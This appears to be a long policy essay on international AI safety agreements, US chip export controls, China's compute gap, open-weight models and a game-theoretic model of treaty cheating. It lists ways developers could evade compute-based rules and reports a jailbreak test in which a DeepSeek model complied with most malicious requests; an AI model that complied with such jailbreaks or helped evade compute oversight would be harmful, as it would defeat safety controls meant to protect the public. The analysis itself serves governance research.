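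He preferred to wait in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what the dangers would look like, and a law written too early might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. That reasoning applies more strongly to an international standard, because many governments have to agree before they can correct it. This is a reason to export a short list of duties first, such as outside testing and incident reports, and leave the details to a body that can revise them.

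In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

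Sacks has a point that the leading companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can. But the plan would give the government power to stop Anthropic's training runs, which is an odd thing for Anthropic to want if it is only after an advantage.

The November plan is much harder for other countries to accept than the June one. Outside tests before release take some of a developer's money and time. A compulsory wait between generations of models lets a foreign rival catch up by two or three months each time, which raises G, the gain from staying out. Nordhaus found that a modest tariff could support a low carbon price but not a high one, and the same logic suggests that access to American chips might persuade countries to accept testing much more readily than waiting.

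### Leaving China out or bringing it in

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's domestic proposals but thinks a coalition of democracies is the wrong basis for the international ones because it excludes the country most likely to build a rival frontier industry. A pandemic designed with AI would also reach the coalition's members, and they can't check what happens in countries outside the agreement. Ryan points out that the nuclear treaties included enemies as well as friends.

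Ryan raises the counter-argument, on Amodei's behalf, that inspections for biological weapons have never worked well. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on them after a decade of negotiations. Ryan proposes to start designing better methods now through a process in the UN General Assembly, and eventually to give a body with wider membership the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. That would satisfy more governments, but Ryan does not explain what would make the United States or China obey that body. Market access might, but of the two plans, only the coalition uses it.

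In his essay, Amodei answers the charge of exclusion by saying the coalition would grow, since any country that meets its standards could join. But the coalition would deny China chips from the first day, and China would have to abandon its political methods as well as adopt safety rules to get them back. That is a very large concession for a government that is already building its own chip industry.

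The other proposals give different answers:

- Trager and colleagues would begin with a small group if necessary. Aligned states trust one another with secrets and can agree faster, but standards written by a few have less legitimacy with the rest. They suggest one set of global rules and a stricter set among allies.
- Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage.
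- O'Keefe leaves the question open. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, he writes, the agreement would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China.
- The JOLT Digest comment would invite countries that could become technologically independent even if they don't share American values, because they might otherwise form a rival group.
- Scher and colleagues start with China. They estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would buy a couple of years.

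Whether a coalition should start without China depends a good deal on the rule. If members only have to test models before release, a coalition without China can still improve the safety of the models most of its citizens use, and Chinese developers that want customers there would have to test theirs too. Waiting for Beijing would delay that for little gain. If the rule limits how fast developers can train stronger models, an agreement without China would mainly help China take the lead. The six-month estimate is rough, and the gap between the two countries changes with every release, but nobody has proposed a believable way to slow down one side alone for long.

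### When chip controls work against safety

The American chip controls exist to keep China behind, regardless of what it does about safety. A safety agreement depends on outsiders believing they will get something for changing their behaviour. One policy can't easily do both, because suppliers that promise chips to countries that follow safety rules would have to sell them to a rival that follows the rules.

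Belfield gives the most direct reply. He argues that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips and have bipartisan support in the United States, so the realistic choice is whether the ban includes a way out. A Secure Chips Agreement would at least let a country buy again if inspectors could verify its assurances. The reply is fair, but it now overstates how strict the controls are. In January 2026 the United States began considering some H200 sales to China without asking for any safety measures in return, and so missed a chance to try the idea on a small scale.

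Amodei deliberately keeps both aims in one plan. He thinks powerful AI will probably be the main source of military strength and wants democracies to have it first, so he would tighten the controls and supports the MATCH Act. The two aims fit together reasonably well for allies, who can accept safety rules and receive chips, but not for China. The coalition's offer to the rest of the world would look more like an alliance than a safety agreement, and governments that want to stay on good terms with both the United States and China may refuse it for that reason alone.

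Belfield accepts that chip controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and algorithms that need less computing power. He replies that the present controls create the same incentives, that smuggling seems limited and that independence from foreign chips is years if not decades away. The last claim is now the most dated, because Chinese companies run some commercial AI on domestic chips, though they can't make enough of them. More efficient algorithms are the more serious side effect, because they would weaken every rule whose coverage depends on computing power.

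### Who writes the rules for poorer states

Ryan also objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, so they could suffer badly from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack. Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting, and argues that a coalition claiming democratic authority loses some of it by writing rules for people who had no say.

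Belfield acknowledges a similar objection to the Secure Chips Agreement. Many governments resent the nuclear treaty for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, and they could see a chip agreement the same way. He mentions Saudi Arabia and the UAE as large buyers that might object to the limits. He mainly answers that restrictions already apply worldwide. That explains why the agreement might not make things worse, but it doesn't give any government a say in the rules.

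O'Keefe would give more say to the states that expect to receive benefits. They would be "in the driver's seat" in deciding what those benefits should be, and would help shape the whole package from the start. He admits that many poorer countries think the nuclear agency's aid has fallen short of its promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. His proposal would give recipients real influence over the benefits, but a few rich suppliers would still control the chips and so the power to expel members.

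Trager and colleagues address the question through the IAIO's board, which would have seats for technical experts, civil society, and states both with and without frontier developers. They also suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves places for the countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. The leading AI states might not join without extra influence, but if they had too much, other states would have little reason to regard the standards as their own.

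The US–Chinese draft gives other countries the least say. Other members could take part in the council's discussions if the two powers invited them, and could join the council if both agreed. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI and is the quickest way to change the rules when the technology changes. A small country would have to accept a limit on its research that it had no part in setting. It might do so if it believed the danger was real, since it would have very little chance of winning the AI race.

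## Why governments and developers might stay out, cheat or leave

Proposals that tie access to chips or markets to AI safety rules work only if outsiders would lose a lot by refusing. In late 2026 American AI chips are hard to replace, because Huawei, China's leading chip designer, makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. American models are much easier to replace, because anyone can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind.

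Governments and developers that accept the rules could still cheat. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they cannot reliably confirm how a developer trained or tested a model.

### How far Huawei is behind

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Its estimates for 2026 put Huawei behind in both the number of chips and the performance of each one.

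| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre in the newest chips | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei is most urgently short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100 chips, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

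Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Chinese toolmakers still can't supply advanced lithography machines. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, relies on the older DUV type. Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements for the advanced machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the right light but had not yet made a working chip.

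The shortage of chips also limits the size of China's data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

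Huawei's software is another weakness. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Chinese companies also report progress in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

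China could therefore keep a serious AI programme going without American chips, though it would struggle to lead. Huawei's output this year would fill about ten data centres the size of Horinger. Other countries have a worse alternative to American chips, because Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make, which leaves few for export. A country with plans for large data centres, such as India or Brazil, would probably lose more from exclusion (L in the joining calculation) than China, which the controls mainly target.

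### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so others can run and modify the models on their own computers. A government can't cut off a country's access to a model once that country has a copy.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a separate Epoch AI comparison.

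In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. On benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 and the newer Fable 5 on 12 of 35 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). As recently as April, American government testers had judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026).

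Anyone may be able to download such a model, but few can run it at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100s can hold in memory. Companies, universities and governments can afford that hardware or pay a cloud company to run the model. People with ordinary computers can use smaller and weaker versions.

Many users choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that they are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A threat to withhold American models would therefore worry hospitals and banks that need the best ones, but many other customers could switch.

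A safety rule can also achieve less if developers outside it release open-weight models. Suppose members of an agreement stop their own models from helping with cyberattacks. If open-weight models are four months behind, an attacker could download one with similar general ability about four months later. The delay may be longer for some dangerous abilities. In May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, though Moonshot announced K3 only ten weeks later.

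### Smuggled and rented chips

China's models are closer to the frontier than its chips are, partly because its developers have used American technology. They buy smuggled Nvidia chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation.

American prosecutors have broken up some large smuggling operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of servers. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price Scher and colleagues used, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, or as much computing power as Horinger has.

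Renting will give China remote access to even more chips, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, slightly more than Huawei's whole output for the year. The Russian-language ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports an October forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

This was largely legal. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company even outside China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. But the requirement did not cover chips that the company only rented.

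The American rule of November 2026 was meant to close that gap, and it had an immediate effect. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

Customers could still get round the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A customer could rent less than that from each of several unconnected providers, or use a front company. Suppliers break the rule only if they have "knowledge" of the use, a legal term that covers more than certainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues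 that Washington can't know how China uses this computing power unless companies have to check who their customers are.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted more aggressively against distillation since September. In October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months and estimated that it could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. The outside option in models is therefore less secure than it looks, because developers need computing power and good training data to keep producing new models.

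### Do export controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls push Chinese companies to build what they can no longer buy. The clearest mechanism is software. As developers move work to Huawei's chips, they report faults and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips attractive to more developers. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun but could help Huawei improve faster than expected from its chip designs.

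Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. Anthropic points out that China's main industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and a national chip fund both began years before the controls. Beijing has recently been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones, which suggests that looser American rules would not have ended the effort. Looser rules could still have slowed it, since Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

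There is strong evidence that the controls preserve a lead in chips. Huawei's best chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Sales to China could narrow the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

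The evidence is weaker for models. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and thinks closing these routes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policy. The restrictions that began this autumn should test its argument. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, computing power probably matters less than supporters of the restrictions think.

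Both sides may be partly right, because the controls can keep China behind for the rest of the decade and still leave it with a better chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmakers would have developed without the controls.

The threat to withhold chips is probably strongest now and may weaken after 2030. For a government that wants to use chips to spread safety rules, this timing matters more than which side is right about the cause.

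### Retaliation with rare earths and car chips

China also has leverage as a supplier. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced controls that would also have covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, much like the American foreign direct product rule.

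Ten days earlier, the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea, each side suspended its measure, the American one six weeks after publication. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) gives 9 November 2026 as the American suspension's end date.

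The dispute over Nexperia hurt companies that had no part in it. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia's management, citing concerns that the company was moving technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's large packaging plant in Guangdong. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and some cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November after talks with Beijing.

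Neither case concerned AI safety, but both show what could happen to a country that helps enforce a chip ban. A safety agreement that excluded China would need members that could withstand a shortage of magnets or basic chips. Most of the harm could fall on members with large car industries. China would also lose business, because customers look for other suppliers after each cut-off, as China itself is doing with chips.

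### Could a developer move to another country?

A developer could respond to a strict safety law by leaving the country that passed it. Moving a head office is fairly easy. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

Moving the computing power is harder. According to figures that Gomes cites, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in GPUs, the processors that train most AI models, and China has about 15%. A developer that left the United States would need a country with enough electricity and chips, and American export law would still cover most of those chips. Washington could then attach the same safety duties to the export licence. Moving also wouldn't free a developer from rules that apply to sales, such as the EU's AI Act, unless it gave up its customers in the EU.

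Instead of moving its head office, a developer could more easily train its most dangerous models abroad. The November chip rule allows this because American companies can still equip their own data centres in the five restricted countries without a licence. To prevent this, a safety law would have to cover the parent company wherever it trains its models. American chip rules already apply to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are located.

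Developers also need staff, investors and cloud contracts, which make it harder to move. A law that requires only testing and incident reports probably wouldn't be burdensome enough to make them leave. A long ban on training stronger models would give them much more reason to go, and might lead other governments to offer to host them.

### What a finished model does not reveal

A customs officer can identify a chip by inspecting it, but a finished model is a file of numbers that doesn't show how much computation the developer used, what data it chose or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. Inspectors can run their own tests, but these don't prove that the developer followed the rules during training. The developer could also give inspectors a different version from the one it uses.

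Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, collects several ways to evade a rule based on computing power:

- A developer can spread a training run over several cloud companies. One run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which produced a model called BLOOM, could have looked like 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² each.
- It can train a model above the legal threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below.
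- It can change a model after inspectors have seen it, because further training on new examples typically needs less than 1% of the original computation.
- It can train over the ordinary internet with machines in many places. Start-ups have done this with models of up to 10 billion parameters, which are still tiny next to Kimi K3.

Ansari rated how close 20 methods of monitoring, checking or controlling AI computing are to practical use. The methods ready now mostly concern buildings and chips, but a safety agreement also needs evidence about what developers do with them.

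| What an inspector wants to know | Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Power use, heat, satellite images and visits | Ready |
| Whether it is training AI | Software that recognises patterns in power and network use | 95% accurate with cooperative cloud companies, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Where a chip is | Timing signals between the chip and known servers | Feasible soon, for less than $1 million over several years |
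| How many operations a training run used | Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | Needs research |
| Which data and methods the developer used | Saved records that inspectors can replay | Needs research |
| Whether the developer ran a particular safety test | A sealed area of the chip that signs a record of the work | Needs research, since current versions don't support work spread over many chips |

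Even the methods that are ready leave a lot of uncertainty. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, even though Huawei was not trying to hide the site.

Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, which would leave other countries with less power to insist on the controls.

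Governments may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could monitor or switch off. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips with a secure second processor that checks what the main one is doing and can block forbidden work. To build trust, two rival blocs could each supply such a processor, and the chip would run only when both gave the same result. A hidden weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other.

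International inspectors would also take apart a random sample of chips from the factory. If they sampled one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. In the invented example of the joining calculation, complying was the better choice only if the chance of detection was above 78%. This sample would reach that level only if a cheat sabotaged about 1,500 chips, and a state might need to sabotage only one to steal a single model.

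### When the first cheat wins

An agreement can survive imperfect inspection if cheating brings little advantage before others notice. Aarne and Petrie model this with two powers that have already agreed to restrict AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too and both race.

They measure every outcome against the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1:

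- V is the value of winning the race.
- d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as losing control of AI.
- w is the chance that the side that cheats first wins the race, if no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. The first cheat can therefore expect V × (1 − d) × w, and neither side gains by cheating as long as this is less than 1. Dividing by the first two terms gives the highest safe value of w:

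w < 1 / (V × (1 − d))

Detection matters because it affects w. If the other side notices the cheating at once and responds quickly, the race is nearly even and w is close to 0.5. If the cheater can work in secret for a year, w may be much higher.

| Value of winning, V | Chance of catastrophe, d | Cheating pays if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

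Aarne and Petrie consider V = 1.5 and d = 10% reasonable, and think inspection with their chips could keep w, the cheater's chance of winning, below the 74% limit those values imply. If winning is worth 3, however, the limit falls below 50%, so a government gains by cheating even when the other side notices at once. Inspection can't sustain an agreement between governments that value dominance that highly.

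The result therefore depends heavily on V, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie note that V would be somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They choose a lower figure because they think governments care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. The 10% is also a judgment, based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

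They also acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first row falls from 74% to about 68%, because the expected outcome of racing is better.

The method of enforcement affects how easy it is to cheat and how much a state gains by doing so. If chips only report what they are doing, a state that cheats gains little time, because its rival can redirect its own unrestricted chips as soon as it finds out. But the agreement could then collapse into a very fast race. If chips block forbidden work, most cheating is impossible, but a state that gets around the block gains a bigger advantage because its rival's chips remain locked.

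The same formula shows whether a leading power would sign. Suppose it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race. With V = 1.5 and d = 10%, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it would refuse. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in six, or if the others offered enough to raise the value of the agreement above 1.08.

Market access could be part of that offer. Chips or trade reserved for members would raise the value of staying in, and cheating would be worth less because cheaters would lose them. In this example, a benefit worth 0.1 would be enough. If winning were worth 3, staying out would be worth 2.16, and trade would have to more than double the value of the agreement.

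### Does exclusion push AI beyond the reach of safety rules?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative can make AI less safe. People who lose access to monitored services may turn to smuggled chips, cloud companies in countries with weaker rules, or models on their own computers, so regulators see less of what is happening. Poorer countries are especially likely to turn to these options. Only 39 countries host data centres for public cloud services, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so open-weight models are one of the few ways for the rest to have AI under their own control.

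The growth of chip smuggling and renting fits this argument well, but other evidence fits less well. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools, but the survey concerns workplace rules, not countries' access to technology. Demand for Chinese models also comes largely from their low price, so many customers would use them even if every American model were available.

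Anthropic responds that easier access would not make Chinese developers more careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When American government testers used a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model, it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also argues that a close race tempts both sides to skip safety work, while a clear lead leaves more time for it. That is plausible, but American developers also race one another, so a lead over China would not guarantee that they slow down.

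Gomes wants chips with built-in checks, so that people could share models widely while the use of computing power was still monitored. The technology is not ready, and older chips would remain in use even once it was. Monitored cloud services at subsidised prices could start sooner. They would suit a ministry or university that wants cheap, reliable AI, but not a government that wants to hide its work.

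The argument against exclusion is strongest when a country has no way to end its exclusion, as under the present chip controls. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country could regain supplies by accepting inspection, but some governments would refuse even that. Continuing to exclude them would do little to reduce oversight, because inspectors had no access in the first place.
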